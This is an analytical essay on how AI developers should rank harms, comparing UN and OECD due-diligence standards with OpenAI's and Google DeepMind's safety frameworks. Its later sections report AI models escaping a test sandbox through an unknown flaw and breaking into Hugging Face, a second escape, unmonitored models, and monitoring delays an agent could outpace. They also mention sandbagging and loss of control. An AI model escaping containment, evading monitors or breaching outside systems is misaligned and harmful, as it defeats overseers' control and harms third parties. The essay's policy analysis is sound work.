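This differs from the philosophers' accounts of remedial duty, because a company's ability to help matters only if it is already involved in the harm. Otherwise, helping is welcome but optional. Under the commentary to Principle 11, good works also don't offset a failure to respect rights elsewhere, so OpenAI's help for water utilities wouldn't make up for a break-in by its own agents.

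### Severity and the effect of delay

Under Principle 14, a company judges severity by a harm's scale, scope and irremediable character. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, explains these terms in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD (2026) gives an example of each:

- Scale is how grave the harm is. Someone uses AI to make explicit images of a person for blackmail.
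- Scope is how far the harm reaches. A biased welfare system cancels the benefits of thousands of families.
- Irremediable character is how far it is impossible to restore people to the position they were in before. A chatbot recommends that a user harm himself.

A company should address all the harms it is involved in. If it can't address them all at once, Principle 24 gives priority to those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The UN commentary adds that severity is relative to the company's other harms, so even a company whose worst harm is fairly mild has a harm to prioritise.

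The order doesn't depend on the kind of involvement, so harms the developer caused get no extra weight. Suppose a developer has overcharged 100,000 customers by $2 each, and workers at a contractor that labels its training images are becoming mentally ill from viewing graphic material. The developer caused the overcharging and is only linked to the illness, but it should deal with the illness first. It still owes the customers refunds, while paying for the workers' treatment is optional. Harms the developer isn't involved in are left off the list, however severe they are.

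Principle 24 covers only delays that would make a harm irremediable, so its test is narrower than cost of delay. It also doesn't settle which harm to address first when one is more severe but delay would make another irremediable. Under the commentary, companies should begin with the most severe harm, "recognizing that a delayed response may affect remediability". Suppose a developer's software has wrongly stopped 5,000 families' benefits, which the government can repay, and tonight will delete the only records that 50 unfairly dismissed workers could use to prove their case. The families' harm is more severe, but only the workers' harm will become irremediable by tomorrow. It would be sensible to save the records first, since that takes minutes.

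Principle 24 also does not mention likelihood. Taken literally, it could put a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction ahead of a certain injury, because no harm is greater in scale or scope, or harder to remedy. The OECD avoids this by ranking harms by both severity and likelihood, though it gives no formula for combining them. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the OECD expects a developer to monitor both and be able to respond to whichever the developer considers more significant at the time.

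### The standard applied to three risks

Suppose the developer's own agents (risk A) break into a hospital's network and copy 20,000 patients' records. The patients' right to privacy is at stake, and so is their health if the hospital has to cancel operations. The UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for businesses, notes that technologies able to make independent decisions raise problems of liability and oversight. But if nobody told the agents to attack the hospital, the developer caused the harm, because an agent isn't another company with which the developer has a relationship.

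The developer should therefore restrict the agents or switch them off, help the hospital recover and provide a remedy for the patients. The harm is grave and affects many people, and no one can make leaked records private again. If the copies are still on the developer's servers, deleting them today may prevent a leak that could not be remedied next month. Risk A would rank near the top on both tests. If the agents had broken into a factory and stolen only a paint formula, there might be no human-rights harm, and the standard would add little to ordinary law.

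Emotional dependence on the developer's assistant (risk C) puts the right to health at risk. The developer causes the harm if its design is what makes people dependent, and contributes to it if the design adds to loneliness they already had. Either way, it should change the design and help those it has harmed. Due diligence covers potential harms as well as actual ones, so the developer doesn't have to wait for trials to settle the question. The OECD lists companionship and mental-health advice among the uses of AI that some frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, particularly for children and other vulnerable people.

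The severity of risk C is harder to judge because it combines different harms. Suppose a million users see their friends a little less often, while 200 become suicidal. The developer should list these harms separately. The 200 come first because their harm is graver and death is irremediable. The harm to the million ranks high on scope, but the standard gives no way to weigh a slight harm to many people against a grave harm to a few. It is also unclear how to treat friendships that people could revive this year but perhaps not in five years.

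In risk B, criminals use another developer's open-weight model to attack a company. If our developer has no connection with the criminals, the model or the company that made it, it has no responsibility for the attack under the standard. It should still check carefully for connections. The OECD expects due diligence from cloud providers, investors and suppliers of code, including contributors to open-source libraries, as well as from companies that build AI systems.

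If the developer hosts the model on its servers, it is probably linked to attacks that customers run there. It should press those customers to stop and cut them off if they refuse, but it doesn't have to compensate the victims. Its involvement may change over time. The OECD describes a company that buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer from viewing them. The company is only linked to the harm at first, but may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. Similarly, a developer that ignored months of warnings about attacks from its servers could owe the victims a remedy.

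The UN counts omissions among a company's activities, so a developer that discovered the criminals' plan and warned nobody might also be involved. The commentary gives no test for which omissions count.

### B-Tech and the OECD guidance

The UN Human Rights Office launched its B-Tech project in 2019 to apply the principles to digital technology. *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (2024) describes the project as a consultation among many kinds of organisation. B-Tech's later work on generative AI includes a classification of human-rights harms and a survey of company practice. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project regards due diligence by the developers of advanced models as an important basis for managing risk throughout the value chain. A hospital or bank that builds a service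 on such a model can't easily inspect how the developer trained it.

B-Tech is also preparing a guide to due diligence for individual products. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports on a July panel where speakers explained why due diligence at the developer's headquarters may not be enough. AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America are generally designed elsewhere, without local laws, data or labour markets in mind, and put through due diligence before they arrive. A developer that consulted only users in its own country could badly misjudge how severe a harm would be in another.

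OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary. It keeps the UN's three kinds of involvement but requires a contribution to be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial ones. It also suggests ways for a developer to keep some leverage after selling a system, such as withholding updates, customer support or the servers the system needs. These measures would do little to stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine.

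The OECD separates involvement from priority less strictly than the UN does. Both rank harms without regard to who caused them, but the OECD says the effort a company puts into addressing a harm should be proportionate to the company's involvement and size and to the harm's severity. A developer could therefore first address a harm it is only linked to and still put more effort into a milder one it caused.

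The exception to working down the list is serious harm that is imminent or already occurring. In that case the OECD, like NIST, advises companies to halt the system's development and deployment.

### Evidence that AI developers follow the standard

There is little evidence that technology companies carry out this due diligence. The OECD cites a benchmark of 150 technology companies, of which only 47 had published principles for their use of AI by 2023. Fourteen of those did so after investors pressed them. Publishing principles is also much easier than carrying out due diligence.

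The World Benchmarking Alliance, which produced that benchmark, has since tightened its criteria for assessments of AI. The only assessment that comes close to meeting them is a study Microsoft commissioned of the technologies it licenses to law-enforcement agencies. The Alliance reports that far more companies acknowledge AI as a material risk than in 2023. But "material" usually means important to the company's own finances, and the UN expects due diligence to also cover risks to the people the company may harm. None of these findings shows the order in which developers deal with harms, so we can't tell from them whether any developer uses Principle 24.

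At the July panel, the OECD said that companies already have the framework they need and that the problem is inconsistent implementation and enforcement. The UN Human Rights Office has also called for binding rules. In a June 2026 report, it recommended due diligence requirements for companies across the AI supply chain, including developers, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

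### Telling "contribute" from "linked"

Whether a company contributed to a harm or is merely linked to it determines whether it has to help with a remedy, and this is hard to decide for a general-purpose model. The OECD acknowledges that such a model may link a company to harms through hundreds or thousands of business relationships. Its main example is a firm that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag those who often criticise their employer. One buyer, already known for breaking up unions, uses the software to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to this harm, because it was a likely result of the intended use, the design lacked adequate safeguards and the buyer had a bad record. If a university instead obtains the software for research and secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer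 gave the seller reason to expect harm.

These tests work well for a product with one purpose but are harder to apply to a chatbot, which has thousands. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10 million users write blackmail messages with it. If the developer knew about them and removed a filter to save money, it has contributed to the harm. If it banned every blackmailer it found and kept improving the filter, it is probably only linked to the harm. Most real cases fall between these two, because every filter lets some misuse through.

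Uncertainty about whether the developer contributed to the blackmail or is only linked to it matters less for setting priorities than for paying compensation. In either case, the developer should try to stop the blackmail, and the severity of the harm determines how soon. It can do this before anyone has settled whether it owes the victims a remedy. But the developer has an interest in calling itself "linked", so somebody else should decide whether it contributed.

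### Companies judging their own harms

The company also ranks its own harms and can easily give a low rank to one that would be expensive to fix. The UN's main safeguard against this is outside scrutiny. A company should consult the people it may harm, use their feedback to check whether its response is working, and report formally if its activities carry a risk of severe harm. The OECD adds that companies should explain how they set priorities. Its national contact points consider alleged breaches of its broader guidelines for multinational companies.

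These safeguards have gaps. Under Principle 18, a company may rely on internal expertise "and/or" independent experts, so its own staff could do all the expert work. The UN commentary recommends independent verification of reports only as a way to make them more credible. The OECD also deliberately avoids specifying which risks to look for, so that its guidance won't go out of date, but this means a company may leave a harm out of its ranking because it never looked for it. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the failure to identify AI's human and environmental risks "a serious gap", though it still finds the guidance useful.

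More fundamentally, Linis-Dinco, in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, objects to classifying human-rights violations as risks at all, because this treats them like business uncertainties and turns them into probabilities. This is a fair warning about how companies talk, but the UN principles distinguish potential harms, which a company should prevent, from actual harms, which it should help to remedy. A developer that has already leaked someone's medical records can't reduce what it owes by arguing that the leak was unlikely. For harms that haven't happened yet, it has to use probabilities or act as if all of them were equally likely.

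### Harms with no identifiable victim

Human-rights due diligence is about "specific impacts on specific people", according to the UN commentary. This focus suits a break-in at a hospital, but not a gradual loss of public trust or of workers' bargaining power (risk D). In the case of bargaining power, nobody can show which workers would have earned more without a given product. Some victims may not know that AI affected them. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports the UN Human Rights Office's warning that features of AI systems can make harms harder to see, explain or challenge. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a harm is small.

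However, companies can set priorities without identifying each victim by name. Under Principle 17, a company with too many business relationships to examine can start with the general areas where the danger is greatest. Scope includes everyone a harm reaches, and the OECD's examples include data centres that drain a community's water. Trade unions can speak for workers as a group. Some victims of risk D are also identifiable, such as organisers whom an employer dismisses with the help of monitoring software.

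The standard's implications are less clear when wages fall because thousands of employers lawfully automate a few tasks each. A fall in wages isn't always a violation of anyone's rights, and each developer can say that its part was too small to count. But a small percentage of a large enough loss can be billions of dollars. The OECD excludes "minor or trivial" contributions but doesn't say whether a company should judge its contribution by its percentage of the loss or by the dollar amount.

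## The criteria AI companies and legislators use

Under human-rights due diligence, each company decides which harms to look for. The largest AI developers also publish frontier safety policies, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. A listed capability can delay a model's release, while work on the risks of unlisted capabilities has to compete for staff with the company's other projects. The criteria for listing a capability therefore also set priorities.

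### OpenAI's five criteria

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability belongs there only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
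3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.
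5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people suffer the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it uses the criteria to identify the capabilities it should prepare for. Three areas met all the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research).

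OpenAI puts another five capabilities in "Research Categories", for those that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. One is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Another is help with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk, and that would-be bomb makers face large physical obstacles, such as getting the fissile material.

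The criteria are pass or fail, so they don't rank risks by expected harm. A disaster with a one-in-five chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance could both count as plausible. If OpenAI can test for a danger that would kill 5,000 people but not for one that would kill 5 million, only the first can be a Tracked Category. This makes some sense for a policy that blocks releases, because a company can't block a model for failing a test that doesn't exist. It makes less sense as a guide to what a new researcher should work on, since she might be able to design the missing test.

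### Urgency and marginal risk in the criteria

The fifth criterion is the one about urgency. "Instantaneous" is close to what corporate risk managers call speed of onset, and "irremediable" is close to the UN's test. Neither term measures how much harm would come from delaying work on a safeguard. A sudden harm could meet the criterion even if it is decades away, while a slow, repairable harm would fail it even if work on the safeguard had to start today.

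The fifth criterion excludes slowly accumulating harms that people could reverse, but its "or" means that irreversible ones can still meet it. In the model town where chatbots replace conversation, for example, the permanent closure of the clubs would count as irremediable.

OpenAI accounts for lead time elsewhere in the policy. A model reaches the first threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. By then, OpenAI must have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments it will need at the next threshold, although it doesn't expect a catastrophe at this one. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

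The fourth criterion concerns the marginal risk of frontier AI as a whole, compared with the tools available around 2021. A danger therefore stays on the list even if a rival has an equivalent model, though under section 4.3 the rival's model may let OpenAI lower its safeguards. None of the criteria covers how far OpenAI would be responsible for the harm. The company's contribution limits the policy's scope, because the policy applies only to OpenAI's own models, but it doesn't affect which danger on the list comes first.

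### The decision to drop persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, though its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm.

One plausible route to a disaster is that forged messages could persuade a crowd that a neighbouring community is about to attack, and thousands could die in the fighting. The risk could also be net new. If a propaganda campaign that cost $10 million in 2021 costs $10,000 with AI, people who could never have afforded one can now run one. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on the case. People who have changed their minds can change them back, but the winner of a manipulated election usually stays in office for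 years.

Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet, partly because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If manipulation put the wrong party in charge of a country without killing anyone or shrinking the economy, the harm would not count. Someone who counted the loss of fair elections as a severe harm could apply the same five criteria and keep persuasion on the list.

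OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to the Research Categories, as it did with nuclear weapons, but it handles persuasion through other policies. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and sets rules in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One of these is human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI admitted that its models don't yet fully meet the new version.

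That admission shows how the two documents differ in practice. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can't release a model with a High capability until it has strong enough safeguards, while the Model Spec sets goals that a model may fall short of after release. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework but said in 2025 that it would keep studying its models' effects on emotional well-being. Even so, no finding about persuasion or dependence would trigger the framework's safeguards.

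### Google DeepMind's policy on manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the opposite choice five months later. It announced that the third version of its policy would include a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

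Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the category, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates that version to 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a way to test how well a model manipulates people and how likely it is to try. Researchers first record participants' opinions on a subject, then randomly assign each person to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI without explicit instructions to steer people, or an AI with such instructions. Afterwards, they record the participants' opinions again, look at how they behave, and explain the experiment to them.

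Persuasion is therefore hard to dismiss as unmeasurable. The results still have the same weakness as short chatbot trials. A change of opinion during an experiment may not last until election day, and a model that has little effect in one session could have more over a year. Google DeepMind called the manipulation level "exploratory" in March 2026.

The definition is also narrow because it is about misuse. It suits a political campaign that uses a model to deceive voters much better than it suits emotional dependence on an assistant (risk C), because a lonely user can become attached to an assistant without anyone misusing it. The company's own staff decide whether a model has reached the level. The commentary on version 3.1 describes the update as an overall improvement but criticises the policy for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

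### OpenAI's policy for regulators

Publishing a safety policy is no longer entirely voluntary. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the EU's AI Act has required leading developers to adopt one since August 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy alongside its first, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations. It wrote this second policy particularly for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

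The legal document covers four categories of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model

OpenAI therefore treats manipulation as a systemic risk in its document for regulators, a year after deciding that persuasion didn't meet its own criteria. The two positions are compatible because the documents define severe harm differently. The document for regulators uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's, and its definition includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

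| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | More than 50 deaths |
| Harm in money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Timing | Instantaneous or irremediable | A single incident |
| Contribution | Net new since about 2021 | The model contributes materially |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered |

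The thresholds differ widely. Damage of $5 billion from a cyberattack would be five times the legal document's threshold but at most a fortieth of the Preparedness Framework's.

"Materially contribute" also differs from "net new" in that a developer couldn't escape the definition just by showing that its marginal risk was zero. If criminals used three developers' models in an attack for which any one would have been enough, each model contributed materially on an ordinary reading. But the word "materially" probably excludes very small contributions, which are typical of harms with thousands of contributors.

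The legal document gives manipulation less attention than the other three categories. For those three, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. It has no such tiers for manipulation and describes its approach there as exploratory. It argues that monitoring for misuse after release is a better safeguard than testing beforehand. This is often true for influence operations, because a short post about an election looks harmless until 10,000 fake accounts publish it at once. The disadvantage is that the harm is found only after the model is on sale.

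### Harms spread over many incidents

The single-incident thresholds suit acute risks. If an agent breaks into a hospital network and 60 patients die, the incident exceeds the threshold of 50 deaths. But if a chatbot's advice contributes to 400 suicides in a year, each after a different conversation, none of them meets the threshold because each incident involves only one death.

OpenAI's definition doesn't strictly exclude the suicides, because systemic risks include, but aren't limited to, those above the threshold, and manipulation is on the list with no numerical threshold. But a developer that searched only for single events that could kill 50 people would miss the suicides.

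It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. Suppose a developer releases an update that makes its assistant flatter people more, and over the next two weeks the assistant encourages thousands of users in dangerous delusions. The victims' lawyers could call the update one incident, and the developer could call each conversation a separate one. Incidents are even harder to identify when workers lose bargaining power (risk D), because no particular update causes the loss.

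The Preparedness Framework might leave out emotional dependence for a different reason, which is that it is hard to measure. OpenAI measures what a model can do, but dependence comes from how a product behaves with particular people over months, and a model no more capable than the last one could cause more of it. Dependence could still meet several of the other criteria. The severity threshold has no time limit and doesn't mention incidents, and a crisis that affected only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users could kill or gravely injure thousands of people.

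Other rules must cover harms like these. Consumer and employment law may cover some of them, and the UN's human-rights standard covers harms from a company's own products even if they develop slowly. But a lawsuit usually starts after somebody has been hurt, whereas a frontier safety policy can delay a release.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it set its severity threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many risks below that threshold. If a company treated every risk as a reason to stop, it might take none of them seriously.

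There is a statistical argument for a short list too. Suppose each risk on the list has its own test, and each test has an independent 5% chance of giving a false alarm about a safe model. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

With a test for each of the 24 categories of risk in the Delphi study, it would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

If tests held up most of a developer's safe releases, the developer would soon start to ignore them or make them easier to pass. Strict safeguards are also expensive. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level before it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. Companies are unlikely to accept such a rule for a danger they can't define.

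This is a strong argument for limiting the number of risks that can stop a release, but a much weaker one for limiting the number that get staff and money. A developer could block releases over three capabilities and separately fund a team to work on emotional dependence, giving the team a target and setting a level of harm at which the developer would have to change the product.

Measurability can also reinforce itself. A risk that researchers study will probably get better tests, which make it easier to track, while a risk that nobody studies stays unmeasurable. OpenAI's Research Categories are meant to solve this problem by committing the company to develop tests for the five capabilities they cover, which don't include persuasion.

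### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity escaped from a closed test environment. According to Nolan, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a real case of risk A because it was acute, came from OpenAI's own agents, and did not depend on a criminal's choice.

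The damage was small by either policy's standards. The break-in affected one company, with no reported deaths, so the harm was almost certainly far below thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and probably below 50 deaths or $1 billion. A developer that ranked incidents only by those figures would have had no reason to prioritise this one.

Both policies cover such an incident in other ways. The Preparedness Framework is about what a model could do, so a small break-in can be evidence that the model could cause a large one. In the legal document, loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls.

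It is harder to say how dangerous the models were under OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyberattacks. The other was unreleased and more capable. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the breach appeared to meet the definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnson, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, agreed, but he noted that the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

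The breach also exposed a weakness in how the criteria divide up capabilities. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of leaving out some safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for an earlier model rated High. OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had put that capability in a Research Category because it thought it didn't yet understand the threat well enough to track it. Safeguards against one of the most urgent risks therefore depended on a capability that OpenAI was still learning to measure. The models that broke into Hugging Face five months later reportedly worked by themselves for days.

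OpenAI had also set priorities within its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do. It was reasonable to direct most of the monitoring at the most likely sources of trouble, but other tool-using models had none, so one wrong estimate was enough to remove the protection completely. Even light monitoring of everything might have caught the escape.

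### How companies moved their effort

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

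Part of this slowdown happened because OpenAI had early evidence that another model, Astra, which was not involved in the breach, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Many Astra experiments stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment experiments first so that this research would lose the least time.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the model. The two steps can take an hour in total, and an agent might break into another company's computers in less time than that.

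OpenAI later made it faster to carry out an order to stop a model. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company's new "Control Room" can do this within 35 seconds, although somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order. The same article describes another escape on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

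Reports conflict on what happened to OpenAI's safety staff. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved its preparedness team in July and moved senior employees to other teams, where they would handle risks such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that the team still existed (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also records the denial, so the earlier Next Web report that OpenAI had disbanded the team is in dispute. There is also no good evidence that the reorganisation was a response to the breach.

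OpenAI's denial shows how a company's criteria can shape its staffing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson mentioned no leader for persuasion or emotional dependence, although other teams may work on them.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In February, Anthropic had given up its firm commitment to pausing. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay he disclosed in November, so the delay isn't evidence that Anthropic was reacting to the break-ins.

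OpenAI's response fits a rule that puts urgent harms from a company's own products first, but it also fits simpler explanations. A break-in brings publicity and possibly lawsuits, and gives engineers a specific fault to fix. Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for the same developments in models built elsewhere, which is closer to risk B than to risk A. None of OpenAI's August measures dealt with slow harms such as dependence, so the breach may have reduced the effort spent on those harms or left it unchanged.

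### The promised new framework

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. It promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and to involve outside organisations. Axios notes that most of the current framework dates from 2023, before models were close to the Critical thresholds it describes.

The change was already late by OpenAI's own timetable. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and linked to the April 2025 version as its current policy. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that these were now good enough for release. The 2025 framework had deferred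 the Critical standard, so OpenAI apparently had to work out the standard at about the same time as it judged whether Astra met it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the three stages a model now passes through at the company: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

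Unlike the five criteria, these stages apply stricter checks as a model gains access to more people and systems, so they can catch a danger that no Tracked Category anticipated. They still mainly defend against models that act without permission or help attackers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the five criteria will change or persuasion will return to the list.

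## Ways to combine urgency and responsibility in one ranking

The criteria in companies' safety policies mostly determine which dangers go on a list. A safety team also needs to choose which to address first, and that depends on how it combines urgency with contribution. The four illustrative risks show how much the choice of rule can affect the order.

Suppose the developer has thought of one project for each risk, and each would keep a team of five engineers busy for a year:

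- A: build a monitor that stops the developer's own agents when they try to enter outside systems.
- B: help hospitals and small businesses fix the software flaws that criminals attack with another developer's open-weight model.
- C: redesign the assistant so that fewer users become dependent on it.
- D: publish data on which tasks employers are automating, for trade unions and legislators to use in the contracts and laws they are negotiating.

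All the figures here are invented. The developer's share is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the developer contributes to the harm, by whichever measure it has chosen.

| Project | Harm averted by starting now | Harm averted by starting in two years | Cost of delay | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Own agents | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million | 1.0 |
| B. Another's model | $60 million | $15 million | $45 million | 0 |
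| C. Dependence | $50 million | $45 million | $5 million | 0.8 |
| D. Bargaining power | $70 million | $22 million | $48 million | 0.2 |

D has the highest cost of delay even though the harm builds up slowly, because most of the negotiations will be over in two years. C has the lowest, because a better design would help future users almost as much if it arrived later.

### Four rules and the orders they give

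The developer could rank the projects by harm averted now or by cost of delay. It could also multiply either figure by

1 + w × share

where w is the extra weight it gives to its own contribution. If w is 0, a harm counts the same whoever caused it. If w is 1, a harm that is entirely the developer's doing counts double, and one with a share of 0.2 counts 1.2 times. With w = 1, the scores are:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
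|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted now | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | D, B, C, A |
| Cost of delay | 30 | 45 | 5 | 48 | D, B, A, C |
| Harm averted now × weight | 80 | 60 | 90 | 84 | C, D, A, B |
| Cost of delay × weight | 60 | 45 | 9 | 57.6 | A, D, B, C |

Risk A comes last under one rule and first under another. Rubenstein (2013), in *Pluralism about Global Poverty*, describes a similar difficulty in reducing poverty. There are several good moral reasons to reduce it, but they favour different activities, so having more reasons doesn't settle what to do first.

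The two unweighted rules suit someone who thinks, like Singer or Kagan, that only the good done matters. Which one applies depends on whether the other projects will still be done later. The two weighted rules add the contribution principle.

The rules differ in how much total harm they avert. Suppose the developer has two teams, which will do two projects now and the other two in two years. Starting with D and B averts 70 + 60 + 10 + 45 = $185 million, the highest possible total. Following the last rule and starting with A and D averts $170 million. The developer would deal with its own agents sooner but avert $15 million less harm, and some of the hospitals that B would have protected would bear that loss. Anyone who gives weight to contribution has to accept a loss of this kind.

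If the developer starts with C and D, the top two when the weight is applied to harm averted now, the total falls to $145 million. Ranking projects this way makes sense only if the developer will never get to the remaining ones.

Ranking by cost of delay has the opposite weakness. Suppose the developer loses one team after the first two projects, so it will finish only three of the four. It does D and B, and after two years it must choose between A and C. The list it made at the start puts A next, but by then A would avert $10 million and C $45 million. The developer should make a new list for each round, and in the last round it should rank by harm averted.

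If the projects differ in length, the team can divide each project's cost of delay by its duration. *Cost of Delay Divided by Duration*, a scheduling guide from the consultancy Black Swan Farming, recommends this for organisations whose scarcest resource is the time of a fairly fixed staff. If A took six months and D took twelve, A would score 30 ÷ 6 = 5 and D would score 48 ÷ 12 = 4, so A would go first even with w at 0. *Why Duration and not Cost?*, from the same consultancy, warns that the rule is meant for scheduling work and is not a great tool for strategic investment decisions.

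### How much weight to give one's own contribution

When the developer ranks by weighted cost of delay, A overtakes B once 30 × (1 + w) exceeds 45, at w = 0.5. It overtakes D once 30 × (1 + w) exceeds 48 × (1 + 0.2w), at about w = 0.88. C overtakes B only at w = 10 and never overtakes A or D. The developer therefore only needs to decide whether a harm of its own counts for less than 1.5 times as much as anyone else's, more than about 1.88 times as much, or something in between, rather than choose an exact value of w.

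A very small positive w would only break ties, while a very large one would give the developer's own harms almost absolute priority, and the order would be A, D, C, B.

Barry and Øverland's view implies that w should be above zero. *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities* adds that respect for people's autonomy supports this, but the argument doesn't give a value for w.

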